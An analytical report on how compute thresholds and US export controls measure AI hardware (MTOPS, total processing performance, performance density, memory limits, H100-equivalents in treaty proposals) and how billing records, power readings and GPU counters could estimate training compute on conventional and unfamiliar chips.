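Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates the answer in FLOP/s. One of its methods starts with the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, which one H100 reaches,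 would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, with the right software.

These figures are for running a brain, while thresholds count the compute used in training. Multiplying the per-second figures by 20 years of learning, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, gives a rough total for the learning.

| Brain's speed | 20 years of learning | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Below the EU's lower threshold |
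| 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Above the lower one, a sixteenth of 10^25 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25, below California's 10^26 |

On the middle estimate, a thousand H100s at half their peak speed could do a childhood's worth of computation in about two weeks. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, that would cost about $640,000. A developer who knew how to make a model learn as efficiently as a child could therefore build something close to human ability without crossing the EU's higher threshold or California's.

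Nobody knows how to do that, and Carlsmith's range covers only the hardware, not the difficulty of finding out how. Evolution also shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any child began to learn, and one could argue that this belongs in the total.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that evolution mostly supplied a learning algorithm and some innate drives, and that the cortex learns nearly all its content during life. In the 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, which performs a little under 10^14 FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed, once developers had the right algorithm and a few years to refine it. In the 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that works more like the brain than like a language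 model to need far less training compute than language models do, and to go from unimpressive to superhuman after very little further research.

Memory is one difficulty for the single-PC estimate. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, but an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. However, a program might not need a number for every synapse. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on how fast people learn and forget, that an adult retains only about 10^9 bits, which would fit easily on the card. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly a million, so memory does not settle whether one PC is enough.

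Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher at Redwood Research, replied to the 2025 post, arguing that progress would be slower. The pace matters for thresholds because early versions of a method tend to waste compute. The first large language models needed far more compute to reach a given ability than current ones do. If a brain-like method improves step by step, its first impressive systems will probably come from training runs large enough for a threshold to catch, and systems that need less compute will follow after regulators have had some warning. If Byrnes is right that little research separates an unimpressive system from a superhuman one, regulators may get no such warning.

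This argument barely depends on neuromorphic hardware. One GPU already reaches the speed in Carlsmith's middle estimate, and Byrnes's PC is a consumer product. A brain-like learning algorithm would run on chips already on sale, and a threshold would miss it because of the algorithm rather than the chips.

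## What does a count of accelerators measure when the chips differ?

A count of chips measures very little, because accelerators differ widely in speed. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second as its H100, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about a seventh as much as the H100. American officials therefore rate each chip and add up the ratings. Their rating accounts well for the bit length of the numbers a chip processes, but it leaves out memory, which gives the H20 and some brain-inspired chips their speed.

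### The measure that officials gave up in 2006

The United States has already had to replace one measure of computing power because the hardware changed. For more than a decade its export controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, dropped MTOPS, saying that it had not kept up with computer architecture and no longer served national security. The new formula came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their controls on arms and goods with military uses.

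One fault of MTOPS was that it gave too much weight to operations on short numbers. Makers of cheap PC processors had added instructions for sound and video that handled several short numbers at once. The formula multiplied each operation by 1/3 plus its bit length divided by 96, which gave a 64-bit operation a weight of 1 and a 16-bit operation a weight of 1/2. A chip that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore doubled its score, though it was no better at scientific calculation. According to the bureau, counting short operations overstated the scientific ability of these machines by up to a factor of two.

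Under MTOPS, clusters of cheap processors also scored as high as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The bureau considered vector supercomputers far more important for national security. Since 1999 people had proposed alternatives, such as counting processors instead of using a formula, or including the speed of memory or of the links between processors. Officials rejected all of them because each one raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

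The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counted only 64-bit (double-precision) floating-point arithmetic. Officials multiplied a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it had vector processors and by 0.3 if it did not, a rough allowance for how the two types performed on real programs. The new control level was an adjusted speed of 0.75 trillion operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a peak speed of 0.83 trillion and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

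To convert the smaller thresholds, officials found a chip that scored close to the old limit in MTOPS, rated it by the new formula and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor, became 0.00001 under the new formula. They also found a limit of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations that nobody had changed when the main control level rose from 260 to 2,000 in 1998.

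Double precision suited physics simulations, but AI developers mostly use short numbers. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, so its Adjusted Peak Performance is at most about 60. A single H100 would therefore fall below the control level for ordinary digital computers, which had risen to 70 by 2023. Officials stopped counting operations on short numbers in 2006 because they considered them a distortion, but needed to count them again when they set controls on AI chips in 2022.

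### How total processing performance works

American chip controls now use total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which in symbols is

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition in one step, which manufacturers count as two operations, so 2 × M is usually the speed on the data sheet. The H100 has a speed of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800 (15,832 from the unrounded speed). In 8-bit arithmetic its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

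The regulation calculates the TPP from the bit length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies and the chip's speed on matrices without zeros. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for the H100 when half the numbers are zeros, but the TPP excludes that figure.

TPP counts a 16-bit operation as exactly a quarter of a 64-bit one, so a chip that does four times as many operations at 16 bits as at 64 bits has the same TPP at either precision. This avoids the fault that inflated MTOPS. Bit-weighted counting like this suits controls on chips better than thresholds on models.

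The formula fits ternary networks less well. It rates a chip that multiplies 8-bit inputs by ternary weights as an 8-bit chip, because it uses the bit length of the longer number. If the chip performed 1,000 trillion such operations per second, its TPP would be 8,000, half that of an H100, although circuits that flip signs and add are much simpler than multipliers. But its maker could argue that a chip without multipliers performs no multiply-accumulates and so has a TPP of zero.

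### Performance density

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were based on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later officials replaced link speed with "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.

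The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wanted to stop buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose a company sold a chip of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000. Three of them together would exceed the main limit of 4,800, though none would alone. Each chip has a density of 6.7 TPP per square millimetre, which puts it under the strictest controls anyway. The table shows the levels listed in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

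| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The 2023 rule let exporters ship data-centre chips in the lighter tier to China without a full licence if they notified the bureau first.

A designer can lower a chip's density by making the chip larger. Large chips are expensive to manufacture, but some designs need the area for other reasons. NorthPole, IBM's inference chip, uses much of its area for memory.

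### What the rules have added since 2023

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit next to an accelerator's processor. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, earlier hardware controls focused on the processors.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied TPP to quantities of chips as well as to single chips. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, however, each buyer outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 1,699 chips, which matches the White House's description of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". Buyers would have had to certify that they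 were within the limit, and exporters to notify the bureau of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

That allowance no longer exists. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the allowance among the provisions the new rule removed.

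Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the total covers all the advanced chips those customers can access, including chips in separate data centres that pool their work. The law firm calls the limit notably low because the old allowance was more than twice as high.

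| Limit | What it applies to | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP | One chip, strictest tier | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 21,000 TPP | One chip, case-by-case review for China since January 2026 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 12 million TPP | Remote access for Chinese and similar customers | 758 | 334 |
| 26.9 million TPP | Yearly allowance for one buyer, now removed | 1,699 | 747 |

A limit on summed TPP allows the same amount of computing performance even as chips improve. If the November rule had set its limit at 758 chips instead, a data centre could have replaced its H100s with B200s and more than doubled its computing performance without exceeding the limit.

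Since January 2025, one control has applied regardless of a chip's rated speed. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall into the strictest tier unless the designer has official clearance or the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule left factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption. For an unfamiliar design, the presumption works better than a formula because the factory does not need to know how to count the chip's operations.

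### What the H20 shows about memory

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 US export limits. It performs 148 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its chip is the same size as the H100's, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, close to the factor of six in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*.

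The H20's memory, however, is faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. To generate one token, a chip has to read every active weight from memory. A model with 70 billion weights in 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can read it 57 times per second and the H100 48 times. Those rates limit how many tokens per second each chip can give a single user, however fast its arithmetic.

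The arithmetic takes much less time. At two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations, so in 8-bit arithmetic the H100 could process about 14,000 tokens per second. The table gives both limits for one user's request and for many requests at once. It ignores the stored data for earlier tokens.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed | Memory limit, one user | Arithmetic limit, many users |
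|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 57 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 69 tokens/s | 14,000 tokens/s |

When a chip handles many requests together, it reads the weights once and uses them for every request. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit with about 37 requests and the H100 with about 295. In practice the chips must also reread data on each request's earlier tokens, so memory still matters in large batches.

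An H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 for work that depends on arithmetic and 1.2 of an H100 for answering one user at a time. Total processing performance (TPP) is a fair guide for pre-training, which is mostly arithmetic. Reinforcement learning mixes both kinds of work, because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them, and a developer could use H20s to generate those answers. The EU counts this generation towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a chip with a low TPP can contribute a good deal to a model's regulated training.

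American officials came to the same view of the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, in China. The government agreed to let sales resume that summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and the MI325X there in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

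The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this decision into effect in January, with limits on both arithmetic and memory speed. It had rejected memory speed as a measure twenty years earlier because it was too hard to define. The bureau now reviews licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just inside both limits.

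### NorthPole and other chips with memory on board

The memory limit works for GPUs, which keep their weights in separate memory chips. NorthPole has no separate memory chips, so its memory speed by this measure is zero, even though its lead over GPUs came mainly from its fast on-chip memory.

NorthPole's TPP is also low. IBM reports about 400 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each card, which gives a TPP of 400 × 4 = 1,600 if IBM counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as the export formula does. If IBM counts them as one, the TPP is 3,200. The chip's area is about 800 square millimetres, so its density is about 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. NorthPole falls outside both tiers in the first case and belongs in the lighter tier in the second.

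The table lists these ratings beside the speeds IBM measured on a model with 3 billion weights. The H100 figures come from the time per token that IBM reported.

| Hardware | Total TPP | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards, 28 requests | 25,600 or 51,200 | 28,356 | 1,110 or 550 |
| H100, 1 request | 15,832 | 400 | 25 |
| H100, 16 requests | 15,832 | 3,300 | 210 |

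By TPP, the 16 cards equal 1.6 or 3.2 H100s. In this test they did as much work as eight or nine H100s handling 16 requests each. An H100 could handle more than 16 requests for such a small model, so the true gap is probably smaller. NorthPole would still answer each user faster, which TPP does not measure.

The HC1 from Taalas, which has a model's weights built into its circuits, is a more extreme case of the same mismatch. It produces 17,000 tokens per second with a model of 8 billion weights, which takes about 270 trillion operations per second. Counted as 8-bit operations, that is a TPP of about 2,200, a seventh of an H100's. But an H100 can read the same model from memory only about 420 times per second, so the HC1 is roughly 40 times as fast for a single user.

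Whether this is a failure depends on the rule's purpose. Neither NorthPole nor HC1 can train a large model, so rating them low does little to weaken a control meant to slow training. A government that wanted to limit how many AI agents another country could run would need to rate them much higher.

### Chips that the rules list by name

Kashif and colleagues worried that performance-based export controls might miss neuromorphic hardware, and the performance limits probably do. Intel gives two speed ratings for its Hala Point machine, and one is 53 times the other. At 8 bits per operation, the machine has a TPP of 160,000 by the higher rating and about 3,000 by the lower, equivalent to either ten H100s or a fifth of one. The lower figure is closer to the rule's method, because the export formula leaves out operations that a GPU skips. By either rating, each of the machine's 1,152 Loihi 2 chips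 has a TPP of less than 140, far below the lowest limit of 1,600.

American controls also list some computers by type, though, whatever their speed. The list, reprinted in the 2023 rule, includes "neural computers" and "optical computers". It defines a neural computer as a device that mimics neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of its connections based on earlier data. Loihi seems to fit this definition because it can learn on-chip, but NorthPole does not fit because its weights stay fixed while it runs.

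Listing chips by type avoids the counting problem, but it covers the weakest research chips as well as the strongest. A designer can also evade the listing by changing a chip so that it no longer fits the description, for example by removing on-chip learning from a spiking chip.

Analogue chips are harder to classify. The performance limits apply to chips with "digital processing units", so a chip that multiplies by passing currents through memory cells may have a TPP only for its small digital part. The same regulation covers analogue computers that contain a controlled chip, but this does not help when the analogue circuit does nearly all the computation.

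### H100-equivalents in treaty proposals

Researchers often express a stock of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated performance. The usual method divides the stock's total TPP by the H100's 15,832, which makes a B200 worth 2.3 and an H20 worth 0.15. Comparing memory speed instead would give a different count for a stock of inference chips.

Some proposals for international agreements set their limits in these units or in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four, all from 2025, set thresholds. The table converts the limits in operations per second into H100s, based on 16-bit arithmetic.

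| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s, or 10^22 FLOP in training | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s), or 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s), or 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s), or 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s), or 10^27 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (the "Pause Button") | – | 10^25 FLOP |

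Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP.

A limit in FLOP/s must specify a number format. Miotti and colleagues' lower limit of 10^17 FLOP/s corresponds to 101 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but 51 in 8-bit, so an owner who wanted to keep more chips would choose the 16-bit speed. Stating the limit in H100-equivalents avoids this ambiguity, because the H100's TPP is the same in both formats.

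The limits on chips and on operations work together. An owner of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could run them at half their peak speed, which gives

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days, and 10^24 takes about four years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that ought to be monitored, but it could hardly complete a banned one before its chips were out of date. Under Aguirre's proposal, a cluster just below the licensing speed would take 231 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for licensing a training run. Under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, a cluster just below the licensing speed would take more than six years.

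Low-precision arithmetic shortens these times. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 16 H100s would reach 10^24 in two years. Seven B200s have about the same total TPP as 16 H100s and can also train in 4-bit arithmetic. If they did 15% of the work in 16 bits, the share needed in the 4-bit recipes that Agrusa and colleagues tested, they would reach 10^24 in about a year and a half. That is still a long time, but a limit that relied on a four-year delay would lose more than half of it, even though the number of H100-equivalents had not changed.

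The seven B200s would also fit in one server, while 16 H100s fill two. A limit of 16 physical chips would be even worse, since 16 B200s are equivalent to 36 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. They expect that as chips improve, the same amount of computing will fit into ever smaller buildings and hidden facilities will become harder to find.

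### How many chips does a large training run need?

TPP also gives a quick way to get from a stock of chips to a training run. A chip's speed in any format is its TPP divided by the number of bits, so

C = S × 10^12 × T × U ÷ b

where S is the total TPP of all the chips, T is the running time in seconds, b is the bit length, and C and U are training compute and utilisation, as in the European Commission's hardware formula. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, over 100 days with the chips at half their peak speed. The run needs 1.16 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the chips must have a peak speed of 2.3 × 10^18. In 16-bit arithmetic that takes about 2,340 H100s, and in 8-bit arithmetic half as many. The last column shows how long the same run would take on 12 million TPP, the limit in the November 2026 rule.

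| Number format | Total TPP | H100s | B200s | Days on 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.0 million | 2,340 | 1,030 | 309 |
| 8-bit | 18.5 million | 1,170 | 515 | 154 |
| 4-bit, with 15% of the work in 16-bit | 13.4 million | – | 373 | 112 |

Under the November limit, Chinese companies could train a model past the EU's threshold in ten months or in less than four, depending on the number format. The limit in TPP stays the same across chips, but it allows larger models as developers learn to train with shorter number formats.

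The 16-bit run would take about 15,600 H20s, if they also reached half their peak speed. A hundred NorthPole cards or a hundred HC1s would not contribute to it, although any total of H100-equivalents includes both.

The assumption about utilisation affects the count more than the change from 16 to 8 bits. The 16-bit run needs 1,950 H100s at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for language models, and 5,850 at 20%, the bottom. An inspector who found 2,000 H100s could not tell from the number alone whether the owner could finish a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days or would need most of a year.

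## Can chip-level monitoring follow AI work onto unfamiliar hardware?

Chip-level monitoring can only partly follow AI work onto unfamiliar hardware. On Nvidia's GPUs, an auditor who knows the number format can already estimate operations from billing records or from counters on the chips. On neuromorphic and analogue chips, an auditor can use the same methods to tell that a machine is running and roughly how large it is, but not yet to count its operations reliably.

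The table lists five methods. Their readiness ratings come from Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, except the rating for GPU counters, which is based on Nvidia's own use of them.

| Method | What it reads | How it gives an operation count | Readiness | Assumption that new hardware breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Type and number of chips, hours | Chip-hours × peak speed × assumed utilisation | Ready | The chip has a known peak speed in a known format |
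| Workload classifiers | Power, network traffic, chip activity | Indirectly, by picking out the jobs to count | Ready for cooperative customers | Training looks as it does on GPUs |
| Facility power | Electricity use | Energy ÷ energy per operation | Ready for coarse detection | Energy per operation is known and steady |
| Counters on GPUs | Activity of the matrix units, clock speed | Utilisation × peak speed × time | In use at Nvidia | The chip has matrix units and counters for them |
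| Purpose-built metering | Operations, through a protected circuit | Direct count, added up across chips | Years away | An operation means the same thing on every chip |

### Billing records and workload classifiers

A cloud company's billing records show what type of chip a customer rented, how many and for how long, which is most of what the European Commission's hardware formula needs. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when it reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. Each company's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out anyone who owns their chips.

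Keeping the running total requires converting chip-hours into operations. If the number format is unknown, that conversion is uncertain by a factor of two on a GPU, and chip-hours are an even less reliable measure of operations on NorthPole and SpiNNaker2.

Inspectors could set an upper limit on how much computation an unfamiliar chip has done instead of counting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check the entries. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This requires knowing only the chips' maximum speed, which is easier to establish for unfamiliar hardware than what the chips actually did. Checking the register is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that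 inspectors re-run part of the declared work on a machine that both sides trust, but an analogue chip gives slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to accept a margin of error.

Machine-learning classifiers help to decide which chip-hours matter by predicting whether a job is AI training from its power use, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity. Ansari cites a classifier that was right 95% of the time across ten model designs on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. That accuracy is less useful when training runs are rare. If a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag about 48 of each, so half its alarms will be false.

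Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who want to avoid detection, and Ansari notes that their accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud companies. They were also trained on data from GPUs. One useful signal on a GPU is the share of instructions that multiply and accumulate, but a spiking chip often adds a weight without multiplying anything. On a chip that learns while it works, training and inference are the same activity, so there may be no separate training pattern to find. A classifier for these chips would need labelled records from machines that use them, and few large machines of this kind exist.

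### Turning electricity into operations

Large training runs use a lot of power for weeks. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Facilities already meter their electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared ones. But climate simulations and financial models also run large computers at full power, and Ansari found no study that measures how often power-based methods misclassify them as AI training. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to classify a state's computing from power readings alone. Small clusters are even harder to monitor this way. Sixteen H100s, the most that one treaty proposal would leave unmonitored, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

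To turn electricity into operations, an auditor divides the energy by the energy per operation:

C = E ÷ e

Here E is the energy and e is the energy per operation, both in joules. The difficult term is e, because chips spend most of their energy moving data. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes only a tiny fraction of a chip's energy to its arithmetic units. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the H100 figures of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from memory. Reading one 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, as much as about 360 operations.

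The average energy per operation then depends on how often the chip reuses each weight. If it uses a weight for only one request, reading the weight and doing one multiplication and one addition takes 188 picojoules, or 94 per operation. If it uses the weight for 100 requests at once, the average falls to about 1.5 picojoules. Energy per operation can differ by a factor of about 60 on the same chip in the same number format. These figures leave out cooling, networking and the host computer.

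Training reuses weights heavily, so its energy use varies less, though it still varies. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) describes repeated training of FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, with the same number of examples in each step. Training took 116 kilowatt-hours on four H100s and 145 on 16, a quarter more for essentially the same arithmetic. Four A100s, an older design, used 121, only slightly more than the four H100s. Yet in *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (2025), the H100 was about 1.5 times as energy-efficient as the A100 on two scientific programs. Even between two chips from the same company, relative energy efficiency depends on the workload.

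### How much the number format changes the answer

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports how much power an H800, a variant of the H100, draws at different numerical precisions. The researchers ran the same matrix instruction at least two billion times and read the chip's power once it had settled. The chip reached its 350-watt limit in every format.

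| Number format | Speed at 350 W | Operations per joule | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 327 TFLOP/s | 0.93 trillion | 1.08 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point | 600 TFLOP/s | 1.71 trillion | 0.58 pJ |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1,239 TFLOP/s | 3.54 trillion | 0.28 pJ |
| 8-bit integer | 1,306 trillion per second | 3.73 trillion | 0.27 pJ |

A power meter would show the same reading in all four cases, although the chip did four times as many operations in the last as in the first. The energy used per operation also depends on the data and the type of instruction. When the matrices contained only zeros, the chip drew less than 200 watts and ran faster. An older type of instruction that the H800 also supports used about a third less energy for each 16-bit operation, but ran more slowly.

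A lightly loaded chip draws less power at lower precision. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, measured about 47 watts in 8-bit and 17 watts in 4-bit on an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. The software processed the 4-bit numbers with an instruction meant for 8-bit ones, so the lower figure may change as the software matures. At full load, a chip uses the saved power to compute faster instead.

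To see how the error could affect a threshold, suppose an inspector knows from electricity records that 4,000 accelerators each drew 350 watts for 30 days. Together they used 4,000 × 350 × 2.59 million seconds, or 3.6 × 10^12 joules, about 1,000 megawatt-hours. The chips were actually H800s doing 8-bit floating-point arithmetic continuously. The table shows what the inspector would conclude from different energy figures. The A100 figures come from the same study, and the figure for Intel's first Loihi chip is 15 picojoules per synaptic operation.

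| Energy figure used | Estimated operations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| H800, 8-bit floating-point (correct) | 1.28 × 10^25 | – |
| A100, 8-bit integer | 1.24 × 10^25 | −4% |
| A100, 16-bit | 6.5 × 10^24 | −49% |
| H800, 16-bit | 6.2 × 10^24 | −52% |
| H800, TF32 | 3.4 × 10^24 | −74% |
| First Loihi chip | 2.4 × 10^23 | −98% |

The run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but an estimate using a 16-bit figure puts it well below. For these two Nvidia designs, confusing the number formats causes a much larger error than confusing the chips. Confusing the chips matters more when one of them is a spiking chip. For example, an inspector who applied the H800's 16-bit figure to a building full of Loihi chips would get an estimate about 26 times too high.

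Even the correct operation count is sometimes debatable. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to do 32-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's 16-bit matrix units by splitting each number into three parts, so one multiplication becomes nine. On a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell products, this drew more power than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but finished in less than half the time, and was about 40% more energy-efficient. Estimating the work from energy use would therefore give a lower figure than for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, even though a counter on the matrix units would record many more operations.

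### Counters that GPUs already have

Monitoring with counters doesn't require knowing the energy per operation. *WattsOnAI* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that collects up to 26 measurements from a GPU and its host computer, including power, clock speed and the activity of the matrix units. Readings every five seconds lengthened a 29-second test by less than 1%, and readings ten times a second lengthened it by about 5%.

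*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) uses two such readings to estimate how hard a whole fleet of GPUs is working. Nvidia had utilisation reports for only about a fifth of the work on a group of its own clusters, and adding the necessary code to every program would have taken too long. The team therefore developed a method that needs no change to the programs.

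It relies on tensor cores, the circuits in a GPU that multiply matrices. In a transformer, matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations, so the rest hardly matters. A counter on the chip gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. But a GPU slows its clock when it gets hot or reaches its power limit, and at a slower clock each second contains fewer cycles. The method therefore multiplies the two:

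Utilisation = (share of cycles with tensor cores active) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in 60% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,500 megahertz, against the tensor cores' maximum of 1,830 megahertz, utilisation is 0.60 × 1,500 ÷ 1,830, or 49%. The counter records whether the tensor cores are busy, regardless of what they are multiplying, so this figure is the same in any number format. Converting it into operations requires the chip's peak speed for the format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip runs at 49% of 989 TFLOP/s, or 486 TFLOP/s, which is 4.2 × 10^19 operations in a day. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same utilisation gives twice as many operations.

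When a run mixes formats, the auditor needs a combined peak speed. If 15% of the operations are in 16 bits and the rest in 4 bits, a GB200 with peaks of 2,500 and 10,000 TFLOP/s has a combined peak of

1 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 2,500 + 0.85 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 6,900 TFLOP/s

The counters don't supply the 15%. It has to come from the developer or from a more detailed inspection.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications in four formats, on H100s and GB200s. After one correction, for padding, its estimates were within two percentage points of the true utilisation in almost every case. A GPU handles a matrix in blocks of fixed size and fills any incomplete block with zeros, which it also multiplies. For large matrices whose sizes suit the chip, padding adds 2% to 3% to the work on average.

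Results from real training runs were less consistent. Across 608 jobs of up to 5,888 GPUs, average utilisation was 25.0% by this method and 25.1% by the training software's own figures, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Their correlation was 0.53, rising to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues left out 82 jobs in which the training software had miscounted its operations.

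Those mistakes matter more for a legal threshold than the method's own errors, because developers use the same kind of software to calculate their totals. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%. The model shrank its data before passing them to most of its layers, but the software counted those layers at full size, which inflated the total about threefold. For another job, which trained a video-generation model, the software reported 26% against the counters' 34% because it left out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Under the Commission's annex, developers must also leave those out, so the lower figure is the legally correct one. An auditor who relied on the counters would overstate the total by about a third.

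The low average also shows how much power-based estimates depend on how heavily a run uses its chips. The H800s in the power tests reached about 80% of their peak throughput. Chips that drew the same power at 25% of peak would have done less than a third of the operations estimated from their energy use.

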